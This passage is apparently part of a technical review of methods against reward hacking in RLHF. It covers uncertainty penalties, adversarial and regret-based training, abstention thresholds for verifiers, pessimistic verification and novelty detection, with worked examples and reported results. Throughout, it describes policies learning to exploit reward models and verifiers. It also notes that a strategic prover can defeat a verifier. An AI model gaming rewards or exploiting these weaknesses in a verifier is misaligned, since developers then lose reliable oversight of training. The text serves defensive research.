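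They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts, again using a larger reward model to supply the gold reward. Training on the mean of the diverse adapters' rewards still led to significant reward hacking. Subtracting a multiple of the rewards' standard deviation eliminated the hacking for the length of the experiment, based on the average of four runs. In a question-answering task with 7-billion-parameter models, the full method also achieved a higher gold reward than training on a single reward model.

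Results from longer training runs are less reassuring. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one network to output a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's score. They define an answer's uncertainty as the average overlap between its score distribution and those of other answers, and subtract λ times this uncertainty from the mean. To detect reward hacking, they trained a validation model on the half of their preference data not used to train the first network.

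With an ordinary reward model, the validation score began to fall after about 1,500 steps of PPO. With the penalty, the score reached a higher peak and began to fall after about 3,000 steps. A five-model ensemble delayed the fall only slightly. The penalty postponed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Hacking may have begun before the score fell, because the validation model was trained on similar data and could share some of the reward model's errors.

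### The cost to unfamiliar good answers

A penalty lowers the reward of an unfamiliar answer whether it is good or bad. Suppose a sound proof with a new method scores 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.4, and a routine proof with some padding scores 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.05. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves 0.5 and 0.65, so training now favours the routine proof.

Zhai and colleagues saw a possible sign that the penalty also suppresses good answers. It raised the gold reward but lowered the ensemble's own average score. They suggest that the penalty limits the policy's exploration of unfamiliar outputs, good or bad, and acknowledge that it may be too conservative about good answers close to the training data. The lower score is only weak evidence, since a penalty that removed only overrated answers would lower it too. Settling the question would require counting the good answers that the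 policy stopped producing.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide clearer evidence that too much pessimism hurts performance. They trained policies against an adversary that can change the scores of the answers to each prompt by a total of δ. Maximising the worst-case reward produced a peak gold reward of 0.79. Ordinary PPO, without the adversary, reached 1.20, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt, reached 1.27.

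Worst-case training can discard useful information. Suppose two answers score 1.0 and 0.8, and δ is 0.5. The adversary does the most damage by lowering the score of whichever answer the policy gives more often. The policy's best defence is to give each answer half the time, even though the reward model scores the first one higher.

Wang and colleagues instead propose minimising the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the policy's reward and the best reward possible under the same altered scores. In the example, the best policy now gives the higher-scoring answer 70% of the time, so it hedges but still uses the ranking. In their experiment, this method reached a gold reward of 1.43. Their adversary has the same budget for familiar and unfamiliar answers, so the poor result for worst-case training is evidence against being equally pessimistic about all answers. A penalty based on a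 good uncertainty estimate should reduce performance less.

### One adversary for the whole policy

Even with a good uncertainty estimate, penalising answers one at a time can be more pessimistic than necessary. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for a single reward model with uncertain last-layer weights, as in the Bayesian last layer. The true weights probably lie within a known region. Penalising each answer separately means scoring it with the weights in that region that are worst for that answer. These weights may differ between answers, even though only one set can be true.

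For example, suppose half of a policy's proofs use more symbols than usual and half use fewer, which the embedding records as +1 and −1. The reward model's weight for this feature could be off by 0.5 in either direction. Penalising each proof separately lowers every reward by 0.5, as if the weight were too high for half of the proofs and too low for the other half. But the same weight applies to every proof. If it is 0.5 too high, the symbol-heavy proofs get 0.5 too much reward and the others get 0.5 too little, so the policy's average reward is correct.

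The researchers' method, AdvPO, has the adversary choose one set of weights for the whole policy. With e for an answer's embedding, ē for the policy's average embedding, M for a matrix that summarises the training embeddings, and b for the size of the region, the comparison is

b √(ēᵀ M⁻¹ ē) ≤ average of b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e).

The left side is the largest drop in the policy's average reward that any single set of weights can cause, and the right side is the average of the separate penalties. They are equal if all the answers have the same embedding. So if the policy always uses the same trick, AdvPO penalizes it as much as separate penalties would. AdvPO's penalty is smaller only when the possible errors partly cancel.

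AdvPO also compares the policy with a set of reference answers, such as those that annotators preferred. The adversary chooses the weights that make the policy look worst relative to these answers, so uncertainty that affects both equally cancels out.

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO with 7-billion-parameter models trained on human preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers in both orders, and human annotators decided ties and cases where its two verdicts conflicted. On assistant dialogues, AdvPO won 36% and lost 24.5% of 200 comparisons against a policy trained with separate penalties based on the same uncertainty estimate. On 100 Reddit summaries, it won 67% and lost 30%. The policy with separate penalties still beat plain PPO on the summaries, winning 50% and losing 30%.

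AdvPO also had the reference answers, so these results don't isolate the benefit of a single adversary. On the summaries, it beat a version of itself without references by 74% to 17%, a wider margin than its lead over separate penalties. Comparing the version without references to separate penalties would test the argument more directly, but the reported results don't include that comparison.

### Weakening the update instead of the score

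Subtracting a penalty can only lower an uncertain answer's score. An alternative is to leave the score alone and reduce its influence on the policy. GRPO makes this easy because it converts the scores for a group of answers to the same prompt into advantages. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. Shrinking an uncertain answer's advantage towards zero weakens both effects, so training also discourages a good answer less when the reward model underrates it.

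Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the sign of the advantage matters most, because a wrong sign makes training reinforce a bad answer or suppress a good one. They compute how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move to flip the sign:

Δ = |advantage| / distance of the answer's embedding from the group's average embedding.

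They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error they want to guard against. If an answer has an advantage of 0.3 and its embedding is 2 away from the average, Δ is 0.3/2 = 0.15. With ε = 0.05, the answer keeps two thirds of its advantage. At the same distance, an advantage of 0.1 would shrink to zero, and a smaller one would change sign, because the multiplier can go below zero. In tests on Reddit summaries and general instructions, the method had the highest win rate in most settings, as measured by a gold reward model. The alternatives included AdvPO and an ensemble with the variance rule.

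Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, shrink advantages according to the width of a prediction interval. Their reward model, UARM, predicts a range of quantiles for each answer's score. They then use conformal prediction, which uses held-out answers with known scores to set how wide the intervals must be to contain, say, 90% of the true scores. This coverage holds for new answers that resemble the held-out ones, but the researchers acknowledge that it may fail for the answers a policy produces during training.

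UARM converts the width of each interval into a noise variance Nᵢ. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores to estimate the signal variance S, the part that reflects real differences in quality. The new advantage is

S/(S + Nᵢ) × (score − group average)/√S.

In the researchers' example, four responses answer a request for a brief, practical tip. A good response scores 8, while a long one full of buzzwords scores 20 and raises the group's average to 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66. If the long response had a noise variance of 100 and the others 1, UARM would cut the long response's advantage to about 0.40. But the good response's advantage would still be negative, at about −0.22, because UARM still counts the unreliable score in the average.

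Pan and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates on three datasets by keeping the half of the test answers with the narrowest intervals. On HelpSteer, the reward model explained 54% of the variance in the true scores within this half, compared with 36% in a randomly chosen half and 40% in a half selected by an ensemble. On the other two datasets, the figures for UARM were 79% and 99%. All three results were the highest of the methods compared. The paper's abstract also reports less reward hacking. However, the experiments evaluate only the reward model, and the paper leaves tests of policy training largely to future work, so it is still unclear whether the reweighting helps a policy.

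### What tuning can change

λ and the size of AdvPO's region control how pessimistic the training is overall. If the region is too small, it may not contain the true weights, and training can go in the wrong direction. If it is too large, the policy learns little. Zhang and colleagues tried four settings and looked for one that kept uncertainty from climbing late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well in their set-up, though they could check this against a gold reward.

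Theory helps only a little in choosing λ. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting the adversary's penalty weight β equal to the strength of the KL penalty, which would leave one fewer constant to tune, though they note that the two play different roles and need not be equal. A KL penalty of 0.01 worked well for Coste and colleagues. Setting β to that value would give λ = 50, which is 100 times the value that worked best in their best-of-n experiments. The proof on which the panel split eight to two would then get a reward of about −35.

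No value of λ can separate a good answer from a bad one if both have the same mean score and the same uncertainty. A larger λ also favours errors that all the members share. For example, the flawed "by symmetry" proof outscores the sound proof in unusual notation by 0.05 before the uncertainty is subtracted and by 0.30 afterwards.

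## Withholding a verdict below a confidence threshold

An answer the verifier is unsure about can outscore its competitors even after an uncertainty penalty. To avoid reinforcing such an answer, the verifier can give no score when its confidence falls below a threshold. The developer then needs a confidence estimate that separates right verdicts from wrong ones, and a way to set the threshold.

### Chow's rule

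In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a character-recognition system should decline to name a character. Chow's rule is to abstain when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from abstaining. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that no other rule has a lower expected loss if the loss from abstaining is constant.

Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a right verdict costs nothing and abstaining costs c. A verdict that is right with probability p has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the verifier should abstain when

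1 − p > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. If a proof is 90% likely to be valid, approving it has an expected loss of 0.1, so the verifier should approve. If it is 70% likely to be valid, approving has an expected loss of 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 for abstaining, so the verifier should abstain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that for c = 0.2 the verifier only has to determine whether p is above 0.8, not its exact value, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

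An exploitable false approval does more damage in training than a false rejection, so a developer might set penalties of 10 for a false approval, 1 for a false rejection and 0.5 for abstaining. To minimize the expected penalty, the verifier should approve a proof if it is more than 95% likely to be valid, reject it if it is less than 50% likely to be valid, and abstain in between.

Developers often find it hard to decide how heavily to penalise abstaining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives. A developer can limit the error rate and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise errors. Either way, the verifier still needs a good estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right.

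### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows how selective risk changes with coverage as the threshold moves. One can draw it by ranking the verdicts from most to least confident and computing the selective risk for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared such curves for language models with up to eight billion parameters. One of them, Qwen-7B, got about 60% of multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark right. Phalod measured its confidence in two ways. The first was the probability the model gave to its chosen option, adjusted for the option's length. The second was self-verification, which means showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading off the probability of "True" as opposed to "False".

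| Coverage | Selective risk, option probability | Selective risk, self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| 80% | 36.9% | 27.1% |
| 50% | 36.2% | 12.1% |

The answers are the same in both columns, so only the ranking differs. Abstaining on half the questions hardly reduces the error rate when answers are ranked by option probability, but cuts it by more than two thirds when they are ranked by self-verification.

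Self-verification did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. AUROC, a standard measure of ranking quality, is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Assigning confidence at random scores 0.5. Self-verification raised Qwen-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.593 to 0.667 on TruthfulQA. Leaving out the length adjustment gave 0.742 on TruthfulQA, without a second query to the model. The smallest model, TinyLlama, scored 0.363 with self-verification, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

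Phalod suggests that a model may detect a slip in its reasoning yet fail to detect that a fluent answer is false, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. If so, self-verification is weakest for errors that come from the model's false beliefs. A verifier with a false belief about what makes a proof valid would confidently approve bad proofs.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

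A confidence of 0.8 rarely means that 80% of verdicts are right, so a developer who wants 80% accuracy can't just set the threshold at 0.8. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) instead uses labelled cases to choose the threshold. Its judge is a language model that compares two answers and predicts which one most human annotators prefer.

Simulating five annotators gives an estimate of the judge's confidence. Each simulated annotator is a prompt that contains five example comparisons with a person's choices, followed by the new comparison. The judge gives a probability for each answer under each prompt, and its confidence is the average probability for the winning answer. For example, if the five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.75.

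Simulated annotators made the judge less overconfident. On a benchmark of chat answers, GPT-4's ordinary probabilities differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of 21.7 percentage points. Simulated annotators reduced this gap to 9.5 points, but prompts with randomly assigned choices reduced it to 11.3 points, so most of the improvement on this benchmark came from varying the prompt rather than from imitating real preferences.

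The threshold comes from a calibration set of about 500 comparisons that people have already labelled. The developer picks a maximum error rate α and an allowed chance of failure δ, such as 0.2 and 0.1. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999.
2. Count the calibration cases above the threshold and the judge's errors among them.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors with probability δ.
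4. If the bound is at most α, lower the threshold and repeat. Otherwise stop, and use the last threshold that passed.

Suppose 200 cases lie above a threshold of 0.9 and the judge gets 30 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 15% and the bound is about 19%, so the threshold passes. At 0.8 there might be 300 cases and 54 errors. The observed rate of 18% is still below the limit, but the bound is about 21%, so the threshold fails. The true error rate could be above the limit, with a lucky sample making it look lower.

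Jung and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set,

P(judge agrees with the human majority, given that its confidence is above the threshold) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee covers the average over all the judge's verdicts. It says nothing about any single verdict or any particular type of answer.

To save money, the full method uses a cascade of judges. A small model judges each case first, and if its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a larger model. Each judge has its own threshold, calibrated on the cases that earlier judges declined to decide. The system abstains if even the largest judge's confidence is too low.

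On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 80% agreement, the cascade exceeded the target at 79.1% coverage, and the two cheaper models gave 88.1% of the verdicts. With a target of 85%, coverage fell to 63.2%. The cascade met this higher target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Setting GPT-4's threshold at 0.85, on the assumption that its probabilities were accurate, met the target in 0.1% of the splits. Choosing GPT-4's threshold by the observed error rate, without the confidence bound, met it in 54.4%. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports that the same cascade met its targets more often with a learned confidence estimate than with simulated annotators.

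At the 80% target, the cascade abstained on a fifth of the cases, and this raised agreement by only two or three points. Annotators also agreed with each other less often on the cases where it abstained (81.5%) than on those where it gave a verdict (90.2%). So its confidence partly measures label noise, which is useful for predicting human preferences but is different from recognising an unfamiliar argument.

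*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies a similar method to factual questions, where an answer is either right or wrong. If the judge isn't confident, it searches the web and tries again, then abstains if it still isn't confident. This requires two thresholds, and the method searches many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. The confidence bound holds for any pair fixed in advance, but a pair chosen from a large search may have passed the test by luck, so the paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs tried. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure.

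### Why training breaks the guarantee

Both methods assume that calibration cases and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and judging answers from another. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage, but the test included no chatbots trained to produce answers the judge favored.

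A policy trained against the judge moves towards answers that the judge overrates, including those it overrates confidently. An earlier example had a type of bad argument that training made more common, from one answer in a thousand to one in eight. A calibration set of 500 answers from the untrained policy has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. Suppose the judge always approves these arguments with high confidence, and on all other answers has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 15%. After training,

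share of answers with a verdict = 12.5% + 87.5% × 80% = 82.5%,

share of answers with a wrong verdict = 12.5% + 87.5% × 80% × 15% = 23%.

The selective risk is now 23/82.5, or about 28%, which exceeds the 20% limit certified during calibration. Coverage has risen slightly, so the developer gets no warning from the abstention rate.

Recalibrating on a newly labelled sample of the policy's answers would restore the guarantee, but only until further training changed the policy. Guarantees that hold for arbitrary new inputs require a different kind of method.

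### How well language models know when to abstain

A developer could let a language model answer "unknown" instead of calibrating a threshold. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 this option when it used its own knowledge to check about 4,000 proposed answers to medical questions. It answered "unknown" for only 2.1% of them, far too few to catch most of its errors. Of its remaining verdicts, 10.3% were wrong, compared with 11.1% when it had to choose between true and false.

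Training may be partly responsible for models answering when they should abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, for example because a key fact is missing or a premise is false. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. In another model family, abstention fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but still gave a definite answer. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct answers encourages models to sound definite.

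The models in that study are now old, and they were answering questions rather than judging answers. This difference matters. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictory facts into tax cases, such as a statement that a couple filed both jointly and separately. The four models most accurate on ordinary cases abstained on at most 15% of the contradictory ones when asked to compute the tax, but flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions when asked only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. A verifier might likewise do better if asked separately whether it can judge an argument, although spotting two conflicting statements in a short text is easier than recognising the limits of one's own judgement.

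Another approach is to make the model defend its answer. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a method called prover-verifier deliberation, in which a prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that can be checked separately. The verifier, usually a smaller model, accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim, in which case the prover must respond. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

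On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier reported answers to 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were correct. Only 52.2% of the withheld answers were correct, so the verdict was informative. GPT-5.4, with a smaller version of itself as verifier, reported answers to 43% of the questions, and 97.6% of those were correct. With Sonnet, a simpler method did better. Sampling eight answers and reporting only unanimous ones gave 91.5% correct at 72% coverage, but it used eight model calls per question instead of about three. The two methods made partly different errors. Both were confident on 54% of the questions, and 96.3% of those answers were correct.

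On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, the signal from the Sonnet and Haiku pair reversed. The answers Haiku accepted were correct 15.2% of the time, 7.1 percentage points below the rate for the answers the system withheld. Sedoc and colleagues explain that Haiku challenged arguments it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. This happened without any training against the verifier. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not show the reversal overall: 59% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. The researchers also assume that the prover honestly defends the answer it considers best, and they warn that a strategic prover can defeat the method. A policy has an incentive to become strategic when its reward depends on the verifier's approval.

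### Withholding approval if any check finds a flaw

A developer mainly worried about false approvals can run several checks and approve a proof only if none of them finds a flaw. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for proofs in ordinary prose. Its verifier has only two verdicts, so when in doubt it rejects the proof rather than abstaining.

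The rule helps because a language model often overlooks a flaw but less often invents one. Suppose one check finds the flaw in a bad proof with probability 0.3 and wrongly objects to a sound proof with probability 0.02. If 12 checks err independently, at least one finds the flaw with probability 1 − 0.7¹² = 98.6%, while a sound proof passes all 12 with probability 0.98¹² = 78%. A majority vote would reject the bad proof only about 4% of the time, because most checks miss the flaw. In the researchers' experiments, majority voting was hardly better than a single check.

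They tested three variants:

- Simple verification repeats the same check of the whole proof.
- Vertical verification splits the proof into chunks of a few lines and examines each chunk closely, with the full proof as context.
- Progressive verification checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as a check finds a flaw. With three levels, it needs at most seven checks.

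The progressive variant gave the best results for its cost. On 1,000 expert-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, it caught 81.6% of the flawed proofs, compared with about 66% for a single check by GPT-5-mini. It also accepted fewer of the correct proofs, 85.0% compared with 91.7%. False approvals therefore fell by nearly half, while false rejections almost doubled. On a subset of the solutions, 12 repeated checks of the whole proof performed slightly better but cost five times as much.

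Some of these apparent false rejections were correct. The researchers reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected and the expert graders had accepted. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders missed in nine of them and a minor error in another nine, and its objection was baseless in only two. For a much weaker model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The stricter rule thus does much less harm with a strong verifier than with a weak one, where it mostly adds false rejections. In training, those would discourage the policy from writing sound proofs.

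As with ensembles, more checks can't help with a flaw that every check misses. Repeated checks by one model are also unlikely to be fully independent, so the calculation above overstates the benefit.

A verifier using the same checks could approve a proof if no check finds a flaw, reject it if most do, and abstain otherwise. With the probabilities in the example, it would approve 78% of sound proofs and abstain on the other 22%, so it would almost never reject a sound proof. But it would also abstain on about 95% of the flawed proofs and reject only 4%. The effect of flawed proofs on the policy would then depend almost entirely on how the developer handled proofs without a verdict.

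## Recognising unfamiliar arguments

A confidence threshold does not catch arguments that the verifier misjudges with high confidence. Novelty detection, which does not use the verifier's verdict, might catch some of them. It needs a score that is low for familiar arguments and high for unfamiliar ones.

### Scoring novelty

One such score is a distance in the verifier's feature space. The developer averages the embeddings of the training arguments and measures how far a new argument lies from the average. Directions in which the training data vary a lot should count for less, so the usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

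(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the new embedding, μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training embeddings. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A proof that differs from the average by 10 in the first number has a distance of 1. A proof that differs by 5 in the second has a distance of 5.

A density detector estimates how probable the argument is under a generative model of the training data. For text, this can be a language model fine-tuned on familiar proofs, which assigns a probability to each token (a word or word fragment). The product of these is the probability of the whole proof. Longer proofs get lower probabilities just because they have more tokens, so developers often average the surprise, −log₂(probability), over the tokens. But averaging can hide an odd step. In a proof of 500 tokens, a single token with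 a probability of one in a million adds only 0.04 bits to the average.

Prediction-error detectors use two networks. A fixed target network turns each input into a list of numbers, and a predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers on familiar inputs. Suppose the target computes 2a + 3b from two features of a proof, b is 0 in every training proof, and the predictor starts as a + b. Training corrects the weight on a but does not change the weight on b, because b never affected the output, so the predictor ends up as 2a + b. For a new proof with a = 4 and b = 0, both networks give 8. With b = 2, the target gives 14 and the predictor gives 10, and the squared error of 16 shows that the proof has a feature that was missing from training.

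This idea comes from research on exploration, where an agent earns extra reward for reaching states where prediction error is high. In a well-known version, random network distillation, the prediction target is the output of a network with random weights.

### Caution

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reverses the sign, so that a high prediction error lowers an answer's score. The target is the first ten layers of a reward model, with the weights frozen. A three-billion-parameter language model, the policy, wrote answers to grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and the researchers trained the predictor on up to 5,000 examples, without labels. Because the predictor learns from the policy's own answers, "familiar" here means typical of those answers, which the researchers use as a stand-in for the reward model's training data.

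They tested the method, which they call caution, on best-of-N selection. For each problem, it picks the answer with the highest value of

r − λ‖P − T‖²,

where r is the reward, and P and T are the outputs of the predictor and the target. The researchers put the reward and the error on a common scale first. When they varied the strength of the penalty, λ served as a mixing weight, from 0 for the reward alone to 1 for the prediction error alone.

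The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers at N = 512. The predictor had seen only GSM8K problems, so the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard test whether it still works on new types of problem.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Prediction error alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
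| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% at a smaller N and then fell as N increased, because a larger pool contains more answers that the reward model overrates. Caution removed most of this decline. On the other two benchmarks, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it worked best.

Ideally, a verifier would withhold its scores on a benchmark like BIG-Bench Hard. Caution can't do this, because best-of-N depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same problem. If all 512 answers are equally unfamiliar, the penalty lowers every score equally and best-of-N picks the same answer. To abstain, a verifier would have to compare the prediction error with a fixed threshold.

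### Why random features did worse

Yu and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a randomly initialised target. At λ = 0.8 and N = 512, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features and 71.2% with no penalty. The random target did worse than the reward model's features at every penalty strength they tried.

Their explanation is that random features carry no information about the task. Most of the ways an answer can differ from the training answers have nothing to do with its quality, and a random target weights all differences arbitrarily. A reward model's layers, by contrast, have learned to represent patterns that matter for judging answers. The comparison doesn't show whether the reward training mattered, since features from an ordinary pretrained language model might have worked just as well.

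A more accurate predictor isn't necessarily a better detector. Predictors with the same architecture as the target had about half the training error of simpler ones, but at N = 512 they reached 78.4% to 80.2% accuracy, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the more flexible predictors also learned to reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers, which removed the signal.

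Their theory covers only random targets. It assumes that true quality depends on a few directions in the embedding, and that the reward model scores those directions correctly but may also respond to others. It also assumes that the candidates' embeddings follow a bell curve. If the irrelevant directions contribute as much variance to the reward as true quality does, plain best-of-N obtains only 71% of the achievable quality, however large N is. With a suitable penalty, the shortfall stays bounded while the achievable quality grows with N, so the fraction lost approaches zero. The proof relies on the prediction error approximating the distance from the relevant directions, as in the example with a and b. It doesn't cover a reward model that makes errors within the relevant directions.

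The detector seems to have relied heavily on formatting. For one problem about laundry, the reward model ranked a wordy solution with the wrong result first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to a missing marker, which the instructions required before the final answer. For another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. A wrong answer with the marker in place would have looked much more familiar to the detector. Judging by these examples, the method may have worked on GSM8K partly because bad formatting and wrong results tended to occur together.

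### Staying within the reward model's data

Caution filters finished answers from a fixed model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a novelty test while the policy is learning. Its reward model outputs both the usual score and a prediction of which token would come next in the reward model's training data. A token is "supported" if its predicted probability in that context is above zero, and an answer is unsupported if it contains any unsupported token. Checking each token separately prevents an average over the whole answer from hiding one unusual token. Language models give every token some positive probability, though, so in practice the test needs a small cut-off.

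To check whether support predicts reliability, Dai and colleagues collected answers that a policy wrote during training and paired them with answers from the starting policy. A larger reward model supplied the correct preferences. The reward model being tested matched those preferences on 75.9% of the pairs with supported answers but only 58.1% of those with unsupported answers, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers grew during training, so part of the gap may come from the policy learning to exploit the reward model rather than from unfamiliarity.

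The training method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), changes the value estimates that PPO uses to decide which tokens to reinforce. A token's value is the reward the policy can expect after choosing it. BSPO gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value. Suppose three possible next tokens have values of 0.6, 0.4 and 1.5, the third is unsupported, and the lowest possible value is −5. BSPO lowers the third value to −5 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the policy learns to prefer the first token.

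Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the algorithm, the policy improves at each step until it is the best, according to the reward model, of those that use only supported tokens. The reward model's errors on familiar answers therefore remain.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of three sizes. BSPO reached the highest gold reward at each size, and its gold reward kept rising throughout training. Most of the alternatives, including PPO with a KL penalty and two ensemble rules, eventually lost gold reward as unsupported tokens became more common. BSPO's policy could also move further from its starting point safely than a policy trained with the KL penalty. BSPO permits changes towards answers that the reward model's training data covers well, while the KL penalty discourages even these.

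BSPO treats an unfamiliar token as the worst possible choice, which is much harsher than abstaining. A sound proof that introduces one new symbol could fail the test, and a flawed proof could pass if each token plausibly follows the text before it. Dai and colleagues also note that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answers.

### Why these scores can answer the wrong question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Feature-distance detectors measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and uncertainty detectors measure whether a classifier is unsure which of its known labels to choose.

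A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs learns only features that help with that task. If an airplane happens to have one of those features, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, hardly better than guessing.

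The same thing could happen to a verifier. If the bad proofs in its training data all contained arithmetic slips, it could learn to judge proofs without representing the order of "for every" and "there exists". A proof that swaps the two could then have nearly the same features as a familiar, sound proof.

Li and colleagues tested whether detectors fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the detectors use it poorly. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the two on the harder sets. They treat its remaining error as the lowest that any detector using the same features could reach, although a nonlinear classifier might do somewhat better. Keeping only the most relevant directions in the feature space raised the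 AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one type of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

Uncertainty detectors flag some familiar inputs and miss some unfamiliar ones. Familiar photographs that show several objects get high uncertainty because more than one label is correct, so the detector is picking up label noise rather than novelty. Images of striped textures, a category absent from training, got the same uncertainty as familiar images.

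Li and colleagues found similar failures with text. For a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pairs passed as familiar. More than 95% of pairs from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two other datasets, also passed. SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so missing that shift may do little harm if the model's labels are still right. QNLI is a greater concern because it pairs a question with a sentence that may contain the answer.

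### The fixes they tested

Perhaps the detectors just need better ingredients. Li and colleagues tried several:

- **Combining feature distance with uncertainty.** This helped with some models and datasets but not consistently. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features, neither part of the combination can distinguish them.
- **Training on outliers.** Teaching a classifier to be uncertain about a chosen set of unfamiliar images improved detection on most test sets, but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the chosen images. It also reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. A verifier trained this way might become unsure about sound proofs in new notation.
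- **Adding an "other" class.** A classifier learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then put bottles and cans in "other", but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Using larger models and more data.** This reduced the error slowly. Even the largest model tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, had a floor of more than 5% on a difficult set.

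They also tested Bayesian methods, which, like ensemble variance, measure missing knowledge. With unlimited training data, a classifier would have no uncertainty about its weights, but some inputs would still be unfamiliar. In an experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew. The problem is less severe for inputs with features that never vary in the training data, as in the earlier example of a Bayesian last layer, but large datasets have few such features.

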